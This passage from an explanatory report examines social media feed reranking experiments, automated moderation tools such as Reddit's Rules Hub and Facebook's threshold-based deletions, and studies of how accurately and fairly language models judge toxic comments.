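An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds, offers some evidence on both questions. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The first favoured posts likely to attract engagement, and the second was chronological. The third limited the influence of people who post constantly, moved toxic posts down and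 favoured constructive ones.

The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Participants in the Challenge reported worse experiences, but the rankings they saw were compared with feeds that Facebook, Reddit and X had refined for years. Brady's team used an engagement-based feed it had built itself as the comparison, which may have been easier to improve on.

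The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Yet its users did not differ significantly from the other users in what they posted, liked or shared. Brady concludes that, at least over two months, ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do.

An extension is also poorly suited to testing whether attackers stop, because it changes only the feed of the person who installs it. If Ines had one, Dana's "go back where you came from" might move too far down the feed for Ines to see, but Dana would still have her usual audience and no reason to notice the change. Marek might well see the comment anyway, since platforms normally notify people of replies. The extension could affect Dana's behaviour only if she installed it herself and became less angry because she saw fewer insults. Piccardi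 and colleagues counted the posts and replies people wrote, but did not report how hostile those posts and replies were.

Testing whether losing an audience discourages abuse would require randomly selecting authors, moving their hostile posts down in everyone's feeds, and tracking what those authors write afterward. Only a platform, or researchers working with one, could do this.

### Phone users and people who declined

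Both extensions worked only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on phones. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to visit X only through its website during the experiment. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so their extension left much of what some participants saw unchanged, which probably diluted the effect. Martin Saveski, who worked on the X experiment, told Scientific American that his team was exploring a version for apps but that this was technically harder.

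Even among desktop users, few people took part. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people, and fewer than 4% of those who completed the screening survey entered the sample. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and completed at least one survey, and only 3,739 answered the last one. People left the reordered groups and the control group at similar rates, so the comparison between them is still fair. But it covers only people willing to let researchers record what they read and write on three platforms, and people who go online to abuse strangers seem less likely than most to agree to that.

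Piccardi and colleagues also excluded independents and people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content. Their result therefore applies to partisans who already saw a fair amount of political content, during an election summer.

### Reordering without notice

Chenyan Jia, who co-led the X experiment, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience. This is good for an experiment, because people who don't know what has changed can't adjust their answers to please the researchers. On a platform it would be troubling, because a company could bury opinions it disliked without readers or authors finding out. Someone whose comment is removed can at least discover that it has gone. The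 experiment also showed that the same tool can make people colder toward their opponents.

Defenders of the method can answer that participants agreed to have their feeds changed and that the extension removed no posts. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) emphasizes the second point. A platform has to put posts in some order, and the comparison by Milli and colleagues shows that the existing order is not neutral.

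These answers are only partly convincing. The readers consented, but the people whose posts were moved down did not. A post that moves down 150 places still exists, but hardly anyone will read it. Two of the Challenge's rankings went further and replaced political posts. The definition of hostility is also open to dispute, because one of its eight attitudes, opposing cooperation with the other party, is an ordinary political opinion. A post that expresses only that attitude is not classified as hostile, since the rule requires four. Even so, GPT-3.5 classified 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. A platform that adopted this rule would therefore probably face accusations of bias, even if every score were correct.

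A better answer is to let users choose. The Stanford researchers have published their code so that others can build their own rankings, and members of the Challenge team are working on feeds that Bluesky users can select. Readers would then know that software was moving hostile posts down, and could switch it off. Authors would still not know which of their posts the software had moved unless the feed showed them. Choice also limits the benefit, because people who enjoy a fight can keep their old feed. Most participants in the X experiment did not know what the extension was doing, so it is still unknown whether a calmer feed would change the feelings of people who chose it for that purpose.

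## Automated rule enforcement on Reddit and other large platforms

Unlike software that only reorders a feed, enforcement software removes comments from the site, often as soon as they appear, and can also warn or suspend the users who posted them. Platforms have long done this with word lists and classifiers. In August 2026, Reddit expanded its test of Rules Hub, a tool that uses language models to apply each community's own rules.

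### Rules Hub and AutoModerator

Reddit's volunteer moderators have a program called AutoModerator, or Automod, that looks for words, phrases or patterns they have listed. It does not account for how a word is used. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a 2016 discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women's genitals. Automod would flag posts that quoted the offensive word, even though the word was the subject of the discussion, and users then had to ask the moderators to restore them.

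Rules Hub instead asks whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). If Dana's forum had a rule against arguing that people deserve fewer rights because of where they come from, a language model could in principle recognise Ines's comment as a violation, although it contains no word that Automod would be looking for. That article and Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, who quotes Reddit's announcement, describe the process:

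1. Moderators write the rules and choose which ones the software should enforce.
2. They decide what happens when a rule is triggered. Rules Hub can send the comment to the moderators' queue, filter it (on Reddit, this means holding it back until a moderator has reviewed it), or remove it.
3. They preview the rule on older posts to see what it would have caught.
4. Once they switch it on, the model judges new posts and comments.
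5. They can read logs of why the software acted and see how each rule is performing.

The second step largely determines how much control the moderators keep. If Rules Hub only adds Dana's comment to the queue, a person still makes the decision, but if it removes the comment, nobody has to read it.

Moderators also have to put into words what they used to decide by feel. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that Reddit communities enforce norms that look the same on paper very differently, including in how much bad language they tolerate. A model given only the rule "be civil" would lack the context that one forum's regulars swear at each other affectionately. The preview could expose such gaps, but only if moderators check what the rule missed as well as what it caught.

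Moderators from more than 700 communities tested Rules Hub before August. Reddit then opened it to all newly created communities and planned a wider release later in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit wants Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over Automod's enforcement work, while Automod keeps its other functions. The company promised not to change existing arrangements until it had tested the replacements with moderators. It also said that Rules Hub was not ready to replace current systems in larger or more complicated communities.

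Some moderators seem to doubt that Reddit's AI moderation tool will ever replace Automod. In *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes one who found that the tool could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. He also quotes a Reddit vice-president who admitted it was "not even close" to replacing Automod. The byline suggests that an AI wrote much of the article, so the quotations are weak evidence, although they fit Reddit's own caution about large communities.

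Press coverage of Reddit's announcement gives the number of test communities but no results, such as figures for wrongful removals, successful appeals or changes in users' behavior. There also appears to be no independent measurement of Rules Hub's effect on toxicity. A count of removals would not measure that effect, because it can rise when people become ruder or when the software becomes stricter. Reddit could measure the effect by introducing the tool to existing communities in random order and having people rate samples of the comments written in each, including those the software removed.

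### Warnings, reasons and second opinions

Language models can also help with enforcement without making the final decision. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Reddit added AI-suggested removal reasons in March 2026 and, in the same update, improved Post Guidance, one of Rules Hub's companion tools. Post Guidance checks a draft against the community's rules and warns the writer before they post it. The update let it check links and the titles of image posts, but not yet the images themselves.

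Giving reasons for removals matters because punishment does not teach people what they should do instead, as *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Chandrasekharan, 2025) argues. If a moderator removes Dana's comment without explanation, she may conclude that the forum bans criticism of Marek. Approving a suggested reason takes less effort than writing one, so more people might get an explanation. But a tired moderator might approve a plausible reason that was not the real one.

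Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models as a second check on some content before taking action. At this later stage, the model can stop another system's mistake, but only on content that system has already flagged. It would not help with a comment like Ines's if the first system missed it.

### Facebook comments on either side of a threshold

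The best evidence that automated removal changes behaviour predates these tools. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) covers 412 million public Facebook comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta. The software detected violence and incitement, so the study is more about threats than everyday rudeness.

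The classifier gave each comment a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it was above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and sent the author a warning. If the author had recently broken the rules, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day.

A randomized experiment would have meant deliberately leaving some threats online. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, comparing comments that scored just below a deletion threshold with comments just above it. If Facebook deleted comments from 0.90 upwards, one that scored 0.899 would be practically the same as one that scored 0.901, but only the second would normally disappear. A sudden change in later behaviour at the threshold is therefore probably due to the deletion.

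Crossing a threshold made deletion more likely but not certain. Facebook might delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reported it, or another system might leave a higher-scoring one up. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of a deletion by dividing the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. In a hypothetical case where crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowers later violations by 0.05 per person, one deletion prevents 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 violations on average.

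The table gives the estimated effect of a deletion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Short threads had 20 comments or fewer when the comment in question appeared. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Whose later comments | Change in violations | Change in all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a short thread | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
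| Other people in a short thread | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) |
| Everyone in a long thread | +2.27 (−3.02 to +7.56) | +43 (−83 to +169) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8 (−42.0 to +22.3) |

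In short threads, deletion reduced later violations by 0.95, more than half of the average of 1.5 in threads just below the deletion threshold. Other people in the thread also broke the rules less, presumably because they had no threat to respond to.

But deletion also cut the number of later comments by nearly half, from an average of 27.7 in threads just below the threshold. If violations had fallen only in proportion to comments, they would have fallen by about 0.7, three-quarters of the actual reduction, so most of the improvement could have come from shorter conversations. Losing those comments may not matter if they would have been part of a quarrel, but the study did not examine what they would have contained.

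The researchers found no significant effect of deletion in long threads. They suggest that people are less likely to notice any one comment among many, and that there were too few long threads for a precise estimate. The confidence interval includes a larger reduction than the one in short threads, so deletion might also work in long ones.

The results for individual offenders are more encouraging. First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, and deletion roughly halved that. After four weeks, the reduction in violations was still significant, but the reduction in comments was not. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The evidence that it didn't deter commenting is weaker, because the four-week estimate for comments is too imprecise to rule out a lasting drop.

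Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. In short threads, the interval runs from 0.10 fewer violations to 0.14 more, which rules out an effect close to that of deletion. The two results are not directly comparable, because Facebook hid milder comments than it deleted. Facebook also sent a warning only when it deleted a comment, so the study cannot separate how much offenders improved because they lost the comment from how much they improved because they were told why.

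As in the Twitter experiment, people who learned to disguise their wording would look reformed, because Facebook's own enforcement both imposed the penalty and counted later violations. The estimates also apply only to comments near the threshold.

Even so, this is stronger evidence of lasting change than the Reddit chatbot experiment provided. The two findings are compatible because the Reddit experiment tested only the added effect of a conversation after a comment had been removed.

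### Hidden comments under advertisements

Companies that advertise on social media have a financial reason to moderate the comments. Park and De Freitas (2026), in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, tested whether moderation improves ad performance. Their first study followed one advertisement by a money-transfer company on the review site Trustpilot for ten months in 2020 and 2021. After five months, the company started using BrandBastion, a commercial AI service that hides harmful comments and answers some of the others.

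The share of clicks that led to a completed registration rose from 1.67% to 1.94%. With more than three million clicks, chance is not a plausible explanation, but other things may have changed between the two periods. The service also replied to customers, so the rise may not be due to hiding comments. In a second field study, managed and unmanaged campaigns for another company ran at the same time, so changes over time would not explain a difference between them. However, the managed campaigns produced 22 purchases and the unmanaged ones 15, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

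These outcomes measure sales rather than civility. Negative comments fell from 57% to 43% of those visible under the Trustpilot advertisement, but hiding the worst comments would lower that share even if nobody became politer. The software removed 4,051 of 8,803 comments (46%), compared with 10% in the earlier period. Park and De Freitas did not follow the commenters.

In online experiments, American women looked at an invented hair-dryer advertisement and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to click on it. In the largest, with 2,485 participants, hiding abusive comments raised the average rating from 34.1 to 46.9, while replies from the brand made no significant difference. The researchers then showed some participants a page, modelled on a feature of X, that listed the comments the brand had hidden.

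| Type of abusive comment | Could readers see what the brand hid? | Rating if the brand hid them | Rating if it left them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the brand | No | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| Attacks on the brand | Yes | 37.5 | 45.2 |
| Abuse unrelated to the brand | No | 55.4 | 49.6 |
| Abuse unrelated to the brand | Yes | 51.2 | 49.6 |

When the page revealed the hidden comments and they were attacks on the brand, hiding them did more harm than leaving them up. Trust in the brand was 41.1 out of 100, compared with 52.3 when it hid nothing, and trust in the platform also fell. Revealing hidden abuse unrelated to the brand caused no such loss, but hiding it no longer had a significant benefit. People seem to object more to a company protecting itself than to moderation. In another experiment, the brand kept most of the benefit of hiding harmful comments when it announced the practice on its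 profile without showing the comments.

If the town council ran Dana's forum, hiding the post telling councillors to rot would look worse than hiding Marek's insult to Dana, even if the same rule covered both. The experiments also show why a company might prefer secrecy. Park and De Freitas suggest that brands do best when the platform reveals nothing, but add that platforms arguably owe readers transparency even if they lose trust by providing it.

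### Scale and the strain on moderators

One argument for automation is the volume of work. MIT Technology Review cites research finding that Reddit's moderators and their tools removed about 17.4 million posts between March and October 2018, or 22% of everything submitted. That is about 70,000 a day, and the site now has over 130 million daily visitors. Volunteers cannot weigh each case at that rate, and without software, many abusive posts would stay up for hours.

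Reddit moderators also have to manually review a queue of reported and removed content, and Chandrasekharan cites evidence that this work has damaged their mental health. Gilbert, who moderates the Reddit community AskHistorians, calls the work stressful, unsupported and "profoundly un-fun" in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026).

Rules Hub spares moderators from reading disturbing material only if they let it act alone. If it sends a threat to the queue, someone still has to read it. If it removes the threat automatically, nobody will notice if it was a joke or a quotation. *LLM-Mod* (2024), an early test, suggests that the model may also miss many violations, leaving people to find them. Moderators could use automatic removal for the rules that attract the most disturbing material and review everything else, though they would still need to check a sample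 of the removals.

### Reasons and appeals

In 2020, when platforms turned to automation during the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) return to that argument in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, and as the title indicates, the group now accepts that automation will not be temporary. Transparency and easy appeals become more important if it is permanent.

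Rules Hub's logs make its actions visible to moderators, but users are the ones who need to know why their comments were removed. Reddit lists "unclear removals" among the obstacles new users face. Without a reason, users cannot get a mistaken removal corrected or learn from a justified one.

An appeal does not always repair the damage from a wrong moderation decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Gilbert writes that AskHistorians moderators have banned real people they mistook for bots. The community has an appeals system, but she has seen people withdraw after being falsely accused of using AI. Those accused often learned English as a second language or have disabilities. Her example concerns suspected AI text rather than abuse, but it shows that human review can also be unfair.

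The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their decision when they remove a user's content, or make it less visible, for breaking the law or the platform's terms. The platform must name the rule it applied, give the facts behind the decision, disclose whether it used automation, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. All but the smaller platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and cannot rely on software alone to decide complaints. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body.

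If these duties applied to the removal of Dana's comment, a language model could make the first decision, but a qualified person would have to supervise the answer to her complaint. A model's written rationale could help the platform explain the decision, but only if it reflects what led to that decision. It is less clear how the duties apply when a volunteer sets the rule and Reddit's software carries it out, since the Act regulates decisions by platforms and has few provisions on volunteers. The duties may also not cover a brand that hides comments under its own advertisement, because the brand is not enforcing the platform's terms.

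The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is a further check on the company. In 2026 the Board opened a consultation on language models. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice, so the consultation alone cannot force the company to change how it uses the models.

### Warning people and letting them put things right

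Many Reddit moderators are more concerned with giving users a chance to correct their own mistakes than with correcting the platform's mistakes through appeals. In *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, Heitmayer (2026) analyses interviews with 32 moderators who together oversee 123 communities. The moderators did not expect people to follow the rules all the time. They described good discussion as a mixture of civil behaviour and continual repair, in which a moderator responds to a violation with a warning or a temporary ban and the person has a chance to do better. They reserved exclusion mainly for people acting in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to put things right.

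*Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, a thesis that sets out the same model of repair, adds that moderators care less about the violation than about the intention behind it, and use warnings partly to find out what the user intended. Rules Hub works from the intent of the rule instead, so it can judge whether Dana's "go back where you came from" is the kind of comment the rule forbids. A moderator who warns her also learns whether she apologises, argues or does it again, which the comment alone cannot show.

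These interviews record what moderators believe and say they do. They do not show that warnings reduce abuse. As Heitmayer also notes, moderators who exclude people for bad faith give up some of the equality required by theories of good discussion. They may treat two people who post the same insult differently because they trust one of them more. For example, they might warn Dana, whom everyone knows from the bakery, but ban Marek.

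Platforms can also combine automation with repair. Facebook's deletions came with an automatic warning, and offenders broke the rules less afterwards. A forum could have Rules Hub hold back Dana's comment while a moderator tells her which rule it broke and invites her to rewrite it. That would protect Marek in the meantime, but a moderator would again have to handle every comment the software caught.

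## How reliably language models judge comments

Rules Hub can enforce a forum's rule only if a language model correctly judges whether a comment breaks it. That judgement can be unreliable in several ways. The model may make an error, such as mistaking a quoted insult for an attack. Verdicts may be inconsistent, changing with the model or the wording of the prompt. People may also disagree about the comment, which leaves the right verdict unclear. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. For example, a model that removed every comment containing the word "idiot" would be consistent but would still make many errors.

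### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared how consistently four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the Perspective API judged more than 1.3 million sentences built from a template. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hostile phrases. Most also had one of 70 endings that encouraged hostility, from mild suggestions to specific calls for harm. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so any difference in a system's average scores for two groups could come only from the groups' names.

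Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. The gap between systems was wider for some targets than for others.

| Target of the hateful sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral's service) | 0.42 (OpenAI's service) |
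| Christians | 0.97 (Mistral's service) | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| Asian people | 1.00 (Mistral's service) | 0.63 (Perspective) |
| Black people, named by the most severe slur | 1.00 (Mistral's service and Claude) | 0.81 (Perspective) |

Part of the gap comes from the systems' different scales. OpenAI's service seems to flag sentences that score about 0.40 or more, and Mistral's those above 0.63, so both average scores for "woke people" were high enough to be flagged. The systems also differed in what they scored as hate speech. Sentences that praised Black people but called them by a slur scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude, and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's service. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's scores for them averaged 0.03.

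Across all seven systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.82 on average and those about race scored 0.79, compared with 0.58 for social class, 0.56 for education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Fasching and Lelkes interpret this as uneven protection, but the lower scores for interest groups could be correct, since most definitions of hate speech don't cover them. The researchers deliberately gave the models no definition, so each model used its own.

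The experiment has no human judgments to compare with the scores, so it shows that the systems disagree but not which are wrong. The researchers are now making that comparison, according to their employer, the Annenberg School for Communication.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models, but other audits suggest that written rules help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave a moderation policy to recent models that handle both images and text, including Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4. The models usually agreed with each other, and 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when the instructions became more or less detailed. The disagreements followed a pattern. For example, Qwen 3.5 often passed content that Gemma 4 had labelled rude, so a forum that switched from Gemma to Qwen could become more tolerant of rudeness without changing its rules.

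### When toxic comments are rare

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform receives a million comments, of which 1% are toxic, and its model correctly classifies 95% of the toxic comments and 95% of the acceptable ones. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 toxic comments, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. Only about 16% of its flags are correct, because acceptable comments outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1.

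The platform could raise the threshold for flagging a comment. Suppose the model then catches 70% of toxic comments but wrongly flags only 0.5% of acceptable ones. Alternatively, people could review every flagged comment before the platform removes it. The table assumes these reviewers are also right 95% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Policy | Comments people must read | Toxic comments removed | Acceptable comments removed | Share of removals that are correct |
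|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no review | 0 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Higher threshold, no review | 0 | 7,000 | 4,950 | 59% |
| Original threshold, human review | 59,000 | 9,025 | 2,475 | 78% |
| Higher threshold, human review | 11,950 | 6,650 | 248 | 96% |

The last policy looks best apart from the 3,350 toxic comments it leaves up. It would suit automatic bans, where a mistake is serious. The threshold can be lower if Dana only sees a prompt to reconsider, because a false alarm then takes just a few seconds of her time.

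The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common toxicity is. Crowd workers judged 7.6% of comments in a large collection from news sites to be toxic. At that rate, 61% of the original model's flags would be correct. An accuracy figure from a supplier's own test is therefore of little use to a forum unless it knows what share of the test comments were toxic.

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022. The tweets covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and 0.7% were hateful on average. The researchers then measured how well detection models ranked hateful tweets above the rest, on a scale where 100% is perfect. The models averaged 87% on specially written test sentences and 40% on existing research datasets, but only 9% on the random tweets. Part of that drop is automatic because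 hate is rare in random tweets, and the language models tested were small ones from 2024. Still, a good score on a research dataset is clearly a poor guide to performance on a real platform.

Human review at this scale is expensive. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public models, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million English tweets a day.

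*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to save labour by having people review only the language model's labels that a second program marked as doubtful. The researchers also checked 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that nobody had reviewed. The model had labelled 200 of these toxic, and seven of those labels were wrong. Of the 4,800 it had labelled acceptable, four were toxic. Toxicity is so rare on GitHub, where programmers share code, that even a model that never flagged anything would have a very low error rate. Four misses in 4,800 suggest that the model missed roughly 100 toxic conversations in the whole unreviewed set.

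A platform can also buy a model built for moderation. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that general-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of the harmless texts in its tests. Four dedicated moderation models raised fewer false alarms, but they could miss more harmful content outside the categories they were designed for. A model can also raise few false alarms because it flags very little. One general-purpose model with a low false-alarm rate passed the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which two others flagged. Like Ines's comment, that sentence denies people a right without using rude words.

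### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and language

The 49,500 false alarms are harder to accept because they don't fall on everyone equally. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had language models label seven datasets and trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the language models more likely to give tweets in African-American English a negative label. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the writer's ethnicity to texts and found that some verdicts flipped, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models' verdicts flipped less often.

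Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, since the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. They measured agreement with the community members' judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than almost all the systems.

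The test was harder for the models than for the annotators. The researchers told the annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Some of the moderation systems could not answer the question, so the researchers counted any warning of harm as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old now.

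Adding fuller definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results of four systems and worsened those of two. One of the improved systems, Google's ShieldGemma, became more lenient towards both kinds of post without getting better at telling them apart. As a result, it wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed uses but was more likely to miss abuse.

Performance also varies with language. In *HateDay*, the best models averaged 23% on the ranking measure for five European languages and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Performance depended on whether the training data covered the groups that people in that country or language attack, while having more data did not clearly help. Political hate, for example, made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German, but research datasets contain relatively little of it. These figures predate current models, which may have narrowed the gap.

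### Giving the model the rules and the thread

Defenders of language models can reply that many of these errors come from missing information, which a prompt can supply. A forum can give the model its rules, explain its in-jokes and include the earlier comments.

Models do seem to lack local knowledge on Twitch, a live-video site with fast, joke-filled chats. In *ToxiTwitch* (2026), versions of Llama and DeepSeek caught 81–90% of the toxic messages in two streamers' communities, but only 25–37% of their flags were correct. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the models' ignorance of each community's nuances.

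But a model given a written rule may still fail to apply it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on one rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording and another covered the commenter's harmful intent. On news comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations of the wording rule, but its overall accuracy was only 63% because it also flagged a lot of mild, joking or quoted language. On the intent rule, it caught only a third of violations, but its accuracy was 91% because violations were rare.

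The correct answers in this test came from another model's ratings, which the researchers combined using fixed formulas and checked against human judgements on a sample, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answers. But the pattern would be a problem for Dana's forum, because the models respond to wording, and the forum's rule against arguing that foreigners deserve fewer rights applies to what Ines means.

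Showing the model the thread can even make its judgments worse. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied 1.25 million news comments labeled by crowd workers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to mistake talking to someone for attacking them. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments the crowd considered acceptable, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, did no better, at 17% and 52%.

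The researchers expected that a model might recognise an ordinary reply if it could also see the comment it answered. Instead, Haiku's tendency to flag comments deeper in a thread grew stronger with that context. By contrast, human raters who could see the previous comment called only 1.2% of a sample of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who had seen each reply alone. The two groups were different people, so the context may not explain the whole difference.

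Some comments depend on context that a model can't get from the forum's rules or earlier comments. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission to Meta's Oversight Board from a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes a video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the caption "6 million" and a juice-box emoji. A model would need to know already that the emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar.

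### When people disagree about the right answer

Human moderators also make mistakes, so Yue and Vance checked individual crowd workers against the majority of the other raters for comparison. A single worker flagged 6% of the acceptable comments that didn't contain "you" and 10% of those that contained it four or more times. Workers made mistakes less often than Haiku, and their mistakes depended much less on that word. In a team of moderators with different habits, mistakes may also partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake across a million comments.

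Scoring a model against the majority label can count a real disagreement as a mistake, though. Suppose five neighbours judge Marek's "greedy idiot" and three call it toxic. The majority label is "toxic", so a model that allows the comment is marked wrong, even though two neighbours would also have allowed it. The label would be the same if all five had objected, so the test treats a borderline insult and a death threat alike. The neighbours could not all score 100% either, since at least one of them is in the minority on every divided comment.

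The majority can also outvote the people a comment affects. If the two immigrants on a panel of five find Ines's comment hostile and the other three see only a political opinion, a model that allows it matches the majority. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective report how much people agree instead of giving only one label, and that its makers define toxicity together with the communities it affects. Platforms would still have to decide whether to remove the comment, but they could use the reported disagreement to choose which cases to send to a person.

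Detailed guidelines reduce disagreement by asking people to apply a definition instead of reporting what offends them. In *HateDay*, annotators trained this way agreed unanimously on 93.4% of tweets, but most of those tweets were harmless and therefore easy to agree on. The hateful tweets that the best models missed were more likely than other hateful tweets to have divided the annotators. Guidelines don't remove the underlying dispute, because whoever writes them has to decide whether a comment like Ines's counts.

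### Judging more than rudeness

A model that could assess the quality of a discussion could identify things a toxicity score misses. In October 2026, Frey and colleagues published *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, a study of 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. They tested several open models and used the one with the best balance of accuracy and computing power required, according to *New Publication from ComAI P6 Project* (2026), an announcement by ZeMKI, the media research centre where Frey works. They looked for reasoning and civility, as well as emotion, storytelling and humour, and concluded that language models can capture these qualities reliably.

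Politicians and other public speakers mostly wrote civil, reasoned comments. Other users were ruder, but they also joked more and engaged more with each other. A bot that rewarded only civility would therefore favour people making polished statements over people talking to each other.

Other evidence suggests that reliability depends on which quality of a comment is being judged. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer methods of measuring interactivity, diversity, rationality and incivility in comments on news videos. The newer methods did better overall, but how much better depended strongly on the quality being measured, and models of the same type varied widely. A forum would need to check its chosen model on each quality separately, and "reliable" would mean only that the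 model agreed with the people who had coded the comments.

### How errors distort moderation experiments

Wrong verdicts also affect the evidence on whether moderation works, because researchers often use a classifier or a language model to count toxic comments. Suppose an AI mediator cuts the share of toxic comments on Dana's forum from 10% to 8%. The model that counts them catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If those error rates stay the same, the measured share falls from 12.5% to 11%, a drop of 1.5 percentage points instead of 2. If the mediator also changes the model's error rates, the measured drop could be larger or smaller.

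| Errors in the mediated group | Flagged without a mediator | Flagged with a mediator | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the control group | 12.5% | 11.0% | 1.5-point reduction |
| Model wrongly flags 7% of acceptable comments | 12.5% | 12.8% | 0.3-point increase |
| Model catches only 60% of toxic comments | 12.5% | 9.4% | 3.1-point reduction |

If the errors are the same in both groups, they only shrink the measured effect. Yue and Vance prove that such errors multiply the true difference by the share of toxic comments caught minus the share of acceptable comments wrongly flagged, which is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 in this example. The forum would need more than twice as many comments to detect the smaller difference. Measurement error could therefore have contributed to the null results for toxicity scores in the Reddit chatbot experiment, but it would not explain why moderators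 removed people's comments just as often.

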